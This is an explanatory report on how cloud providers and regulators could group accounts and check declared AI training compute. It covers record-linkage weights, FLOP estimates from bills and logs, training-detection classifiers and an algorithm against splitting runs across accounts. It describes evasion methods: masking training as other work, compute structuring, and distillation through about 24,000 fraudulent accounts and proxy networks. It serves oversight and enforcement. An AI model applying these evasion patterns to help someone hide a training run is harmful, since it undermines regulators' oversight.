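Record linkage, which banks can use to match customers, also works for cloud accounts. As before, a match multiplies the odds that two accounts have the same owner by *m*/*u*, where *m* is the rate of agreement among same-owner pairs and *u* is the rate among unrelated pairs. *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide for the free record-linkage software Splink, describes *m* as largely a measure of data quality and *u* as a measure of coincidence.

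Analysts usually take the logarithm of this ratio to base 2, so they can add the evidence instead of multiplying it. A match adds log₂(*m*/*u*) bits, and each bit doubles the odds. If the total is *M* bits, the probability of a match is 2ᴹ/(1 + 2ᴹ). Zero bits means 50%, four bits about 94%, and seven bits about 99%.

The following example uses invented figures for two accounts at one provider:

1. Before looking at any details, the odds that two accounts have the same buyer are 1 to 10,000. That is log₂(1/10,000), or −13.3 bits.
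2. Both accounts use the same card. This is true of 60% of same-buyer pairs and one in 10,000 unrelated pairs, so it adds log₂(0.6/0.0001), or 12.6 bits.
3. The total is −0.7 bits, which makes the probability of a single buyer only about 38%.
4. Both accounts also came through the same reseller. This is true of 50% of same-buyer pairs but also of 20% of unrelated pairs, so it adds only 1.3 bits. The probability rises to 60%.
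5. The two companies have a director in common. If this is true of 30% of same-buyer pairs and one in 2,000 unrelated pairs, it adds 9.2 bits. The total is now 9.8 bits and the probability is 99.9%.

The chance that two accounts sharing a card have the same buyer is only 38% because there are so many unrelated pairs. If the provider has 10,000 accounts, they make about 50 million pairs, of which about 5,000 have the same buyer. Of those, 3,000 share a card. But one in 10,000 of the unrelated pairs also share one, which adds another 5,000. So only 3,000 of the 8,000 pairs that share a card have the same buyer.

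A mismatch counts against a link, but often not by much. In the example, 40% of same-buyer pairs use different cards, so a card mismatch subtracts only 1.3 bits. A missing detail should count as zero, and Fellegi and Sunter's *Theory for Record Linkage* builds this into its weights. An examiner who treated a blank ownership field as a mismatch would separate accounts merely because the provider kept poor records.

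Fellegi and Sunter's method sorts pairs into links, non-links and possible links that a person must review. The analyst chooses how many false links and missed links to tolerate, and the method then makes the group of possible links as small as those limits allow, because manual checking is expensive. The expense matters less for an examiner who is interested only in customers with thousands of chips, because there are few such customers and a mistake about one could be serious.

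The approach worked well in an early test on ordinary records. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) describes how Howard Newcombe and colleagues linked 34,138 Canadian birth records to 114,471 marriage records in 1959. They found about 98.3% of the true matches, and about 0.7% of their links were wrong. Cloud accounts may be harder to link than those records, because buyers may hide that they control several accounts and resellers may fill in the account details for them.

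Nobody appears to have published values of *m* and *u* for cloud accounts. A provider could estimate *u* from random pairs of accounts, after removing pairs known to have the same owner. It could estimate *m* from customers that have already put their accounts under one payer, but that estimate would probably be too high. These customers are more likely to use one card than customers that keep their accounts separate, and the examiner mainly needs help with customers that keep them separate.

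### Evidence counted twice

As with bank customers, evidence can be added up only if the signals are independent. Cloud billing breaks this assumption when one AWS customer takes over paying another's bill through a service called Billing Transfer. The transferred bills always use the payer's tax and payment settings, according to *New*, AWS's post announcing the service, so matches in both settings can come from a single transfer.

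Two unrelated customers can therefore appear to share a payer, a bank account and a tax number simply because they buy through the same reseller. If the examiner in the example had counted a shared tax number as new evidence, with the same *m* and *u* as the card, then without any new information the score would have risen by another 12.6 bits and the probability from 38% to 99.97%.

Binette and Steorts review models that allow for such connections between details. In one comparison they cite, these models were more accurate when the details were poor at telling people apart, but made little difference when the details were good. An examiner can also avoid much of the problem by treating the payer, card and tax number as one signal when they come from the same billing arrangement.

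The method scores each pair of accounts separately, so it may link account A to B and B to C but find no connection between A and C. The examiner then has to decide whether the three form one group. A long chain can be weak evidence that all its accounts have the same buyer, even if each link is strong. If eleven accounts form a chain of ten links, and each link has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. Before adding up the group's GPU-hours, the examiner should check whether the total depends on one or two doubtful links.

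### Unrelated customers with the same payer

Resellers are probably the largest source of false merges. AWS (2025) lets a reseller take financial responsibility for many customers' organizations from a single account, while the customers keep control of those organizations. AWS's *Transfer billing management to external accounts* explains that a reseller can also pass its own bill and all its customers' bills to a distributor, which then pays AWS for everything. An examiner who grouped accounts by payer might therefore put the customers of several resellers in one cluster.

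A provider can't tell from the payer alone how the owners of the accounts are related. AWS's *Best practices* says that an account whose bill somebody else pays may belong to an end customer, an affiliate or a subsidiary. Accounts usually belong under one buyer if their owners are subsidiaries of the same company, but usually not if their owners are only customers of the same reseller. The provider can still tell the customers apart, because the payer receives a separate invoice for each organization, identifying the account that incurred the charges.

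Investors also pay for computing that they don't direct. The venture capital firm Index Ventures agreed to pay Oracle for Nvidia chips and let the start-ups it had invested in use them for free, according to *AI Investors Hoard GPU Power*. Another investor, Andreessen Horowitz, runs a programme called Oxygen. *How GPU Access Helps Startups Be Agile* (Midha and Harris, 2024) describes it as a way to spare start-ups from long and expensive contracts. Clark reported in *Andreessen Horowitz Is Building a Stash of More Than 20,000 GPUs* that the firm was renting the chips to its start-ups and planned to expand to more than 20,000.

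If those chips were all H100s running at their rated speed, they would reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days with 8-bit numbers, or about six with 16-bit numbers. An examiner who treated the investor as the buyer could mistake this for one large undeclared training run, when dozens of start-ups had each trained or run something much smaller. An investor may also sit on each start-up's board. The accounts would then share both a payer and a director, the combination that gave 99.9% in the example, but still have different buyers.

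Universities produce similar clusters. CloudBank, a US programme funded by the National Science Foundation, gives researchers access to commercial clouds. Its portal automatically creates accounts for approved projects on Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft clouds, according to ACCESS's *CloudBank*. The researchers have no invoices to pay, according to the University of Central Florida's *NSF CloudBank*. UC San Diego's *National Science Foundation-funded CloudBank Now Operational* reports that CloudBank deals with the cloud companies through a single firm, Strategic Blue. Researchers who don't know of each other could therefore have the same intermediary behind their accounts.

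Managed service firms cause the most difficult false merges because they both pay for and run their customers' systems. Their engineers may log in to fifty customers' accounts from one office, with keys that work in all of them, so these customers would match on the strongest signals in the table.

Andromeda has some features of both an investor and a managed service firm. The investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross set it up as a group of supercomputers, with more than 4,000 GPUs, for start-ups they had backed. Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *Andromeda* that it now buys capacity from smaller cloud companies on behalf of start-ups, and can install its own software for dividing work among the machines. Two competing start-ups might therefore have the same buyer on paper and similar software on their servers.

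Analysts exclude CoinJoins before clustering Bitcoin addresses, and an examiner could similarly exclude the cards of known intermediaries before grouping cloud accounts. In the earlier example, about 5,000 unrelated pairs of accounts shared a card. A single reseller that paid for 100 unrelated customers would account for 4,950 of them. Excluding that reseller's card would leave about 50 unrelated pairs alongside the 3,000 same-buyer pairs. The chance that a shared card meant a single buyer would rise from 38% to 98%, assuming that none of the 3,000 pairs had used the reseller.

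Fellegi and Sunter's weights can make part of this adjustment automatically. A match on a rare surname counts for more than a match on a common one, and a card on three accounts should likewise count for more than a card on 300. This doesn't help with a new reseller that has only three customers. The provider may know from its partner programme that the customer is a reseller, but otherwise someone will have to ask whether it is.

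An examiner who discounts the reseller's card can also miss real links, because one buyer may have two accounts with the same reseller. The examiner would have to ask the reseller who its customers are. Egan and Heim suggest that providers should, where relevant, investigate the details of anyone a customer sublets its computing to. For large amounts of computing, this would be more useful than another check on the reseller's identity.

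### Subsidiaries that buy separately

An honest company can look like several buyers because its cloud accounts aren't combined automatically. AWS's *How do I set up consolidated billing for my organization?* covers customers who own several accounts and receive a separate invoice for each until they choose to consolidate them. Even after consolidation, a company whose accounts are with different AWS selling entities gets a bill from each.

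Northlake Labs, the invented developer from earlier, has a US parent company that buys computing for research and a Norwegian subsidiary, acquired last year, that buys computing for training. The subsidiary has kept its own bank, tax number, managers and office network. The two accounts therefore share almost no details in the provider's billing records, and each mismatch lowers the score. The best evidence of a link is probably a company register that names Northlake as the subsidiary's owner, but the examiner would have to look that up separately.

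Common ownership may not be enough to group accounts under one buyer, because a holding company can own two AI developers that make their own decisions and train their own models. The definition of a buyer depends on who controls the accounts, so the examiner would want to know who approves spending, who can log in and whether the two companies work on the same model. Large data transfers between accounts would be useful evidence for grouping them, especially if a subsidiary regularly sends its parent files the size of a trained model.

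AWS combines usage across an organization when it calculates volume discounts, so a company that keeps two large accounts apart may pay more. If two heavy users haven't combined their bills, that is only slight evidence that they are separate buyers, because subsidiaries may want to keep their own budgets and a buyer that wanted to stay hidden might accept the extra cost. Billing Transfer weakens the evidence further, because it lets one account pay for several organizations while AWS still calculates each organization's discounts separately.

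Groups also change over time. A company may sell a subsidiary, or either side may end a billing transfer. Billing transfers start on the first day of a month and end on the last day of a month, so the records clearly show when the payer changed, but not when control changed. An examiner who groups accounts as they stand in December could wrongly attribute to a buyer the hours that a subsidiary used in March, before the buyer owned it.

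### Anthropic's grouping of fraudulent accounts

The nearest real test comes from companies that sell access to AI models. Some of their customers use the models for distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is common and often legitimate, but Anthropic forbids competitors to use Claude for it and doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) attributed three distillation campaigns to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Together, the campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, so the scale of the copying became visible only when Anthropic grouped the accounts. The case concerned access to a model rather than rented chips.

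| Developer | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, technical infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

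Anthropic also compared IP addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic mentions shared payment methods only in its description of DeepSeek. The evidence from product plans and other companies is particularly useful because it comes from outside the accounts and is less likely to repeat an error in the grouping. An examiner of cloud accounts could similarly check whether a suspected group's heavy use ended shortly before a developer released a model.

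Just Security reports that OpenAI described similar behaviour to a US House committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. These cases suggest that a provider can sometimes link accounts even when the customers are trying to hide, but they don't show how often it succeeds. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in naming the three developers, but it gave no error rate for individual accounts. It had no complete list of the developers' accounts, so it could not have known how many it had missed.

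Anthropic also faced the problem that resellers pose for a cloud examiner. The developers bought access through proxy services, which resell AI models through large networks of accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the developers' traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Grouping the network's accounts would have identified the proxy service, but not which customer sent each request.

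Anthropic could separate them by looking at the requests. A single prompt might seem harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it, all aimed at the same ability, suggested that somebody was collecting training data. According to Heim and colleagues, a cloud provider usually can't inspect its customers' code or data, so it would have to rely on network traffic, power use and the timing of jobs. But it would have far fewer accounts to compare than Anthropic did.

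## Converting usage and payments into compute and comparing them with the declaration

According to Ansari, the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' self-reported compute figures, and none has an independent technical way to check them. After grouping the accounts, the examiner has each buyer's total GPU-hours and payments, and converts these to FLOP to compare them with the declaration. The conversion is simple arithmetic, but some of the inputs don't appear on a bill, so the result is a range.

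### The conversion formula

Compute in FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

The factor of 3,600 converts hours to seconds. Peak speed is the manufacturer's rating for the chip in operations per second, and utilisation is the average share of that speed the job achieves. An H100 working with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOP/s). At 40% utilisation it performs about 1.4×10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million GPU-hours.

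A detailed bill gives the hours and the type of chip but not the number format. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and the European Commission wants developers to count operations equally at any precision. The same hours could therefore produce up to twice as much compute. The examples below assume 16-bit numbers unless stated otherwise.

The bill also doesn't show utilisation, the share of their peak speed that the chips reach on average. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and one broken server can stop a whole run. The provider may have a reading called "GPU utilisation", but on Nvidia's chips this measures the share of time the chip was doing any work. The reading can be nearly 100% while the chip runs at 40% of its peak speed. An examiner who put that reading into the formula would get about two and a half times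 the true compute.

### The Commission's two methods

Developers may estimate their compute by any method, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two common ones. The guidelines aren't legally binding, though the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

The hardware-based method uses the formula above, with GPU-hours split into the number of chips and the time they ran. If the number of chips changed during the run, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 H100 GPU-hours to train a language model. At a peak of 989 TFLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%, that is about 6.6×10²³ FLOP (the Commission gives 6.5×10²³).

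The architecture-based method ignores the chips and works from the model's design. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a forward pass through the model takes about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four. The total is therefore roughly:

Compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

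For a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, this gives 7.5×10²² floating-point operations. The shortcut applies to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so putting the full parameter count into the formula would overstate their compute.

A notice to the Commission must give the estimate to two significant figures and describe how the developer calculated it. This description may help an examiner more than the estimate does. If the developer used the hardware-based method, the examiner can compare the declared chip count and running time directly with the bills. If the developer used the architecture-based method, the estimate doesn't depend on the bills, so agreement between them is better evidence.

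The guidelines' 30% margin applies to the reported figure, so a developer that reports 8.0×10²⁴ FLOP as its best judgement may have used anything from 5.6×10²⁴ to 1.04×10²⁵. Any estimate above about 7.7×10²⁴ leaves room for a true total over the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission also expects a developer whose estimate is below the threshold to keep monitoring its usage and to notify if the total passes it, so the margin is a weaker excuse for failing to update a forecast than for making an imprecise one.

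### What counts towards the total

The Commission counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions. A cloud provider charges the same for an hour of compute whether or not the Commission counts it.

| Use of computing | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
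| Training existing weights that the developer builds into the model | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluating the model or testing it for dangerous behaviour | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments that only taught the staff something | No |
| Training a parent model for distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
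| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | No |

The last exception affects which utilisation figure to use. To save memory, a developer may discard the results of the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. If it repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. A measured utilisation of 40% is then equivalent to 30% when only countable work is included.

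Compute can also count toward a model's training total without appearing on the developer's bills. If the developer starts from weights that another company trained, the other company paid for that training. An examiner also needs bills from before and after the main run, because the developer may have generated synthetic data months before pretraining started, and the Commission treats a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model, even after release.

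Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for a broader count that includes discarded versions of the model and the teacher models used for distillation, because developers could otherwise move work into exempt activities. They give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose reported development cost of under $6 million left out the cost of R1, a stronger model that DeepSeek used to teach it. They would exempt open resources that the developer got free from others, and work done only to reduce risks to society.

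A broader count would be easier to check against bills, because the examiner would have fewer hours to subtract. It would still leave some disputes, such as how much basic research to attribute to each model. Casper and colleagues also want developers to produce an itemised report that outsiders can audit, and an examiner could compare its entries with the billed hours. They propose a separate threshold for cost too, which an examiner could check against payment records without converting them into FLOP.

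### A worked comparison

Suppose the Commission asks Northlake Labs, the invented developer from earlier, about its newest model. Northlake declares 8.0×10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold. It calculated this figure with the architecture-based method, from 100 billion parameters and 13.3 trillion tokens. Its grouped accounts show 9 million H100-hours and payments of $24 million.

1. Nine million hours are 3.24×10¹⁰ seconds of chip time.
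2. At the full 989 TFLOP/s, the chips could have performed 3.2×10²⁵ FLOP.
3. At 40% utilisation, they would have performed about 1.3×10²⁵. A range of 30% to 50% gives 0.96×10²⁵ to 1.6×10²⁵.
4. The declaration and its margin cover 0.56×10²⁵ to 1.04×10²⁵.

The two ranges overlap between 0.96×10²⁵ and 1.04×10²⁵, so the bills are consistent with the declaration but don't confirm it. Most of the range from the bills is above the threshold.

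The overlap matters less because Northlake will also have used some of the 9 million hours to run experiments, restart failed runs and serve its users. At 40% utilisation, the declared run would have taken about 5.6 million hours, which leaves 3.4 million for this other work. Billing records therefore put an upper limit on the size of a buyer's training run, which may have been much smaller.

### Estimates from payments alone

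If the examiner has payments but no hours, the range gets wider because the price has to be guessed. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of completed rentals from specialist AI clouds stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. An implied rental price had reached $2.95 by 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026), a less reliable source, lists July prices from $1.38 on small clouds to $12.29 for short-term rental from the largest ones.

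| Price per H100-hour | Hours that $24 million buys | Compute at 30% to 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| $1.38 (lowest listed) | 17.4 million | 1.9 to 3.1×10²⁵ |
| $2.74 (completed rentals) | 8.8 million | 0.94 to 1.6×10²⁵ |
| $2.95 (late November) | 8.1 million | 0.87 to 1.4×10²⁵ |
| $3.53 (advertised median) | 6.8 million | 0.73 to 1.2×10²⁵ |
| $12.29 (highest listed) | 2.0 million | 0.21 to 0.35×10²⁵ |

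The three middle prices give a range of 0.73×10²⁵ to 1.6×10²⁵, which is not much wider than the range calculated from the hours. With all five prices, the highest estimate is about 15 times the lowest. A developer renting thousands of chips for months is unlikely to pay either extreme, but the examiner would still need the price for the contract's date and length. Some price indices can provide this, including one described in SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* that tracks prices for most major chips on terms from on-demand rental to five years.

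The type of chip matters even more. At the late November prices, $24 million and 40% utilisation would give these results:

| Chip | Price per hour | Peak speed | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | 989 TFLOP/s | 1.2×10²⁵ |
| B200 | $9.52 | About 2,250 TFLOP/s | 0.82×10²⁵ |
| H200 | $6.88 | 989 TFLOP/s | 0.50×10²⁵ |

The H200 costs more than the H100 mainly because of its larger and faster memory, which the formula ignores. Its price also rose 14.7% in a single week. An examiner who knew only that Northlake had spent $24 million on AI chips couldn't tell whether it had paid for enough computing to pass the threshold.

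Payments are more useful for checking the hours. Northlake paid $2.67 an hour, close to the October index, so the two records are consistent. If it had paid $0.80, somebody else might have covered part of the bill, or the provider might have given it free credits. A price of $10 could mean some usage records were missing or the chips were not H100s. The check doesn't work for contracts that set no hourly price.

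### Job logs, cluster size and network traffic

The best way to narrow the range is to identify which jobs used the hours. A large cluster has a scheduler, a program that assigns jobs to chips and usually records each job's start time, end time and number of chips. These logs can be very long. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes a published set from the Shanghai AI Lab with 880,000 jobs from six months of 2023, including pretraining, fine-tuning and inference (running a finished model). An examiner could start with the jobs that used the most GPU-hours, since a run near the threshold would be one of the largest.

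A customer that rents whole servers often runs its own scheduler, so the provider may not have its logs. The examiner would then have to get them from the developer and check that the hours in the logs add up to the hours on the bill. This check would reveal jobs missing from the logs, but not jobs that were falsely labeled.

Suppose Northlake's logs divide its 9 million hours as follows:

| Work | Million H100-hours | Counts? |
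|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 4,096 chips for 60 days | 5.9 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and private synthetic data | 0.5 | Yes |
| Exploratory experiments | 0.7 | No |
| Serving users | 1.9 | No |

Only 6.4 million hours now count, which cuts the range to 0.68×10²⁵ to 1.1×10²⁵. The range still includes the threshold, so the examiner needs a better figure for utilisation. Northlake can show how fast its model processed tokens. Its declared 13.3 trillion tokens over 60 days come to about 2.6 million a second. To train a 100-billion-parameter model at that rate, with six operations per parameter per token, the chips must have averaged about 376 TFLOP/s each, or 38% of their peak speed.

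This is plausible, so the declared model is consistent with the hours. If Northlake had claimed only 4 trillion tokens, utilisation would come out at 11%, and the examiner could ask why the company had paid for so many chips and used them so poorly. The test is weaker if Northlake can misstate both the parameter count and the token count, because it could choose values that give a believable utilisation. If the company has published the model's weights, anyone can check the parameter count.

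The declared 8.0×10²⁴ FLOP covers only pretraining. At 40% utilisation, fine-tuning and synthetic data add about 0.7×10²⁴, for a total of 8.7×10²⁴. Northlake should have included them in the declaration, but the total is within the 30% margin and below the threshold.

Cluster size can rule out a large run even without job logs. At 40% utilisation, 256 H100s would need more than three years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A buyer that used 9 million H100-hours in a year without ever connecting more than 256 chips probably ran many smaller jobs, although an examiner would still have to consider whether some of those jobs belonged to the same run.

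Network records can narrow the range further by showing which servers exchanged data and so could have worked on the same job. Low internet traffic is another clue that a job was a pretraining run, since pretraining needs little outside communication once the data has arrived.

### Classifiers that recognise training

A provider could automate part of this work with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones. Ansari cites 95% accuracy in identifying AI training across ten kinds of model, using data such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset. That dataset contains readings, such as chip and memory use, from more than 3,000 AI jobs.

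Those jobs were very different from a frontier training run. Researchers ran most of the labelled examples themselves, so the software and data were probably more uniform than those of real customers. The jobs also used few hardware configurations and ran at a far smaller scale than the thousands of connected chips that train a leading model. Ansari considers such classifiers usable now with cooperative customers, but says accuracy falls when a developer spreads training over several providers.

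More recent tests have used newer chips and language models. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second across 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate at telling training from other work. It recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly labelled about 3% of the rest as training. No machine in the test had more than eight GPUs.

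The provider can also measure power from outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples. The samples covered 17 open models (4 to 21 billion parameters) and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data, though accuracy fell for some jobs they had deliberately disguised.

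The clearest sign of training was the update to the model's parameters at the end of each step, which depends more on memory than on arithmetic and changes the chip's power signal. Every training sample in the test included at least one complete update. A large run may take longer than five seconds between updates, so a provider would probably need longer recordings.

A power meter for a whole data centre is easier to install, but its readings mix many jobs. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models this mix as one dominant training run on top of smaller training and fine-tuning jobs. For comparison, it replaces the dominant run with inference and keeps the smaller jobs. This comparison is realistic because a data centre with no large run may still be doing plenty of training.

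If a classifier performed as well on a buyer's records as Rahman and Tajdari's did in testing, its errors would have little effect on the estimated total of training hours. Suppose a buyer used 7 million hours for training and 2 million for serving users. The classifier would miss 77,000 hours of training and wrongly count 61,000 hours of other work, giving an estimate of 6.98 million. But a classifier could also mislabel an entire large run, which would leave the estimate short by millions of hours.

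Even a classifier that perfectly separated training from inference wouldn't show which hours count. Failed experiments, parent models and auxiliary models involve training, but the Commission excludes them. Generating private synthetic data counts, although it looks like inference because it uses only forward passes. Reinforcement learning mixes training and inference, since the model produces many answers before each update. An examiner who discarded everything labelled inference could therefore underestimate the total.

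### Comparing the records with the declaration

The comparison has three main outcomes. The examples use Northlake's 9 million H100-hours, of which its logs attribute 6.4 million to work that counts.

| Outcome | Test | Example | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | The records allow the declared amount, and other work explains the remaining hours | Northlake declares 8×10²⁴ | Accept the figure, or measure utilisation if the range includes the threshold |
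| Unexplained surplus | The hours that appear to count give more than the declaration plus 30%, even at low utilisation | Northlake declares 4×10²⁴ | Ask what the hours were for, and check the grouping |
| Impossible shortfall | All the hours at full speed give less than the declaration minus 30% | Northlake declares 10²⁶ | Look for missing accounts, other providers or the developer's own chips |

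In the surplus example, the margin raises the declaration to at most 5.2×10²⁴. The 6.4 million hours give 6.8×10²⁴ even at 30% utilisation, which is still more than the declaration allows. This could have an innocent explanation, since Northlake may have mislabelled a failed run in its logs, its chips may have performed unusually badly, or some of the accounts may belong to another company. If the examiner had only the billed hours and no logs, a surplus would be even weaker evidence of a false declaration, because most AI companies use a lot of computing for other purposes.

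The test for a shortfall has to favor the developer, so it assumes that the chips ran constantly at the H100's peak 8-bit speed of 1,979 TFLOP/s. Nine million hours could then produce at most 6.4×10²⁵ FLOP. A declaration of 10²⁶ FLOP means at least 7×10²⁵ after the margin, which is more than the chips could have produced. Since a developer has little reason to exaggerate its compute to a regulator, the examiner's records are most likely incomplete. The developer may also have started from weights that somebody else trained.

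Many results will fall between these outcomes. If Northlake declared 3×10²⁵, its hours would be enough only if the chips ran at 94% of their 16-bit peak, or 47% of their 8-bit peak. The 30% margin would lower those figures to about 66% and 33%. The examiner would need to know the number format before deciding whether anything was missing.

If a heavy user of computing has sent no notice at all, the examiner can compare its records with the threshold instead. These are the H100-hours needed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP:

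| Assumption | H100-hours needed |
|---|---|
| Full speed with 8-bit numbers | 1.4 million |
| 50% utilisation with 16-bit numbers | 5.6 million |
| 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers | 7.0 million |
| 30% utilisation with 16-bit numbers | 9.4 million |

A buyer whose complete records show fewer than 1.4 million H100-hours can't have done a training run over the threshold on those chips. Between 1.4 million and 5.6 million hours, such a run would need 8-bit numbers or unusually high utilisation. Above 5.6 million hours, the examiner has good reason to ask for job logs, even though the buyer may have spent every hour serving users.

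## Training runs split across accounts and providers

A developer could train one model on chips rented through several accounts, keeping each account below the level that would prompt questions. This is compute structuring, the counterpart of splitting cash deposits. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) gives the most detailed published method for detecting it. Seferis and Fist support the method by reasoning through the ways a developer might split a run, but have not tested it on any provider's records.

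### Three forms of compute structuring

- **Sequential jobs.** The developer trains the model in stages, each under a different account or provider. Seferis and Fist consider this the simplest and cheapest form, because the technical work hardly changes. The part-trained model has to move from one account to the next.
- **Parallel jobs.** Several accounts train copies of the model at the same time on different data, and regularly combine what the copies have learned. The accounts have to exchange data throughout the run.
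- **Masking.** The developer makes training look like something else, such as serving users or forecasting the weather. The chips still do at least as much work as the training requires.

### The five assumptions

The method depends on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training.
2. Providers can record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and energy use without reading the customer's code or data.
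3. Providers can verify who their customers are.
4. Providers can report large jobs and their owners to each other or to a central body, with codes in place of names.
5. Developers want to finish a model within about 18 months.

The second assumption is the safest, since providers already keep most of these records. Seferis and Fist say providers already have to verify customers' identities, but Egan and Heim found no such duty for US providers in 2023, and the proposed US rule never took effect. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that meeting the fourth assumption is mostly a political problem, because the United States, the EU and China would have to cooperate.

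Under the fifth assumption, Seferis and Fist aim to make secret training take at least three years, rather than to make it impossible. They call such a delay "effectively safe" because other developers would have moved far ahead by then. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, by the time a three-year run finished, others could train an equally capable model with about a twenty-seventh of the compute.

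### The two algorithms

Seferis and Fist use four thresholds, which they would set roughly as follows:

| Threshold | What it measures | Suggested level |
|---|---|---|
| C | Total operations | The legal threshold for combined jobs, and about a hundredth of it for a single job |
| R | Operations per second | Low enough that a frontier model would take three to four years |
| B | Data rate between servers | About the speed of the best links between AI chips |
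| D | Data exchanged between jobs | The model's size times the number of updates, reduced by a few orders of magnitude |

The first algorithm classifies each job:

1. If the customer declares the job as training, it counts as training.
2. Otherwise, the provider works out the job's theoretical operations, its speed and the data rate between its servers.
3. If all three reach their thresholds (C, R and B), the job is "training". If only one or two do, it is "potentially training". If none does, it is "non-training".

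The second algorithm looks for a split run among one customer's jobs:

1. It discards the jobs that the first algorithm classed as non-training.
2. It adds up the compute of jobs that ran one after another.
3. It adds up the compute of jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more data than D.
4. It adds up combinations of the two.
5. If any total reaches C, or any combined speed reaches R, it marks the customer for inspection.

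The main strength of this design is that it uses the size of a job instead of its appearance. Classifiers that recognise training by its power use or memory traffic may fail on a disguised job. Seferis and Fist argue that a developer can add activity to a job, such as fake internet traffic, but can't remove the operations that training needs. Their argument is convincing for total compute and speed, but less so for the data rate, because some training methods are designed to reduce communication. A large job that used these methods would still reach one of the other two thresholds.

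### Gaps in the second algorithm

The second algorithm starts from a customer identifier, so someone must already have grouped the customer's accounts. Suppose Northlake's US parent and its Norwegian subsidiary, which share almost no billing details, each rent 600 H100s. If R is set at the combined peak speed of 1,070 H100s, the two companies reach it only together. The algorithm would combine their totals only if the examiner had already identified them as one buyer. The data-exchange test has the same limit, since it compares jobs only within one customer's list.

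An examiner could run that test across all large customers instead, and treat heavy private traffic between two of them as a reason to ask whether they share a buyer. The examiner shouldn't then count the same traffic again as evidence that they split a run.

As written, the algorithm includes only running or scheduled jobs. To detect sequential training, a provider would also have to keep finished jobs on the list, probably for at least the 18 months in the fifth assumption. But the algorithm would then add up sequential jobs even if they were unrelated, so a laboratory that trained twenty separate models in a row could pass the threshold without training a large one. The examiner could reduce these false alarms by checking whether a model-sized file moved from each job to the next.

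The algorithm also checks every subset of a customer's jobs, and the number of subsets doubles with each extra job. Thirty jobs have more than a billion subsets, and fifty have about 10¹⁵. Fortunately, a provider can get the same answers with much less work:

- If all of a customer's flagged jobs together fall short of C, every subset does too, so one sum clears most customers.
- A series of jobs can't have a higher average speed than its fastest member, so the provider only has to check the speed of each job.
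- For parallel jobs, union-find, the algorithm that clusters Bitcoin addresses, can join any two that exchanged more than D. A thousand jobs make fewer than 500,000 pairs.

### How many customers the speed threshold would flag

Seferis and Fist prefer false alarms to missed training runs. They consider the false alarms acceptable because only a few companies can afford frontier training, but their speed threshold would flag much smaller customers than these.

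For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and a period of three years (about 9.5×10⁷ seconds), R is about 1.06×10¹⁸ operations a second, the combined peak speed of about 1,070 H100s. At the October rental price of $2.74 per GPU per hour, these would cost about $2.1 million a month. For the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, R would be a tenth as high, and a customer could reach it with about 107 H100s, which would cost about $210,000 a month.

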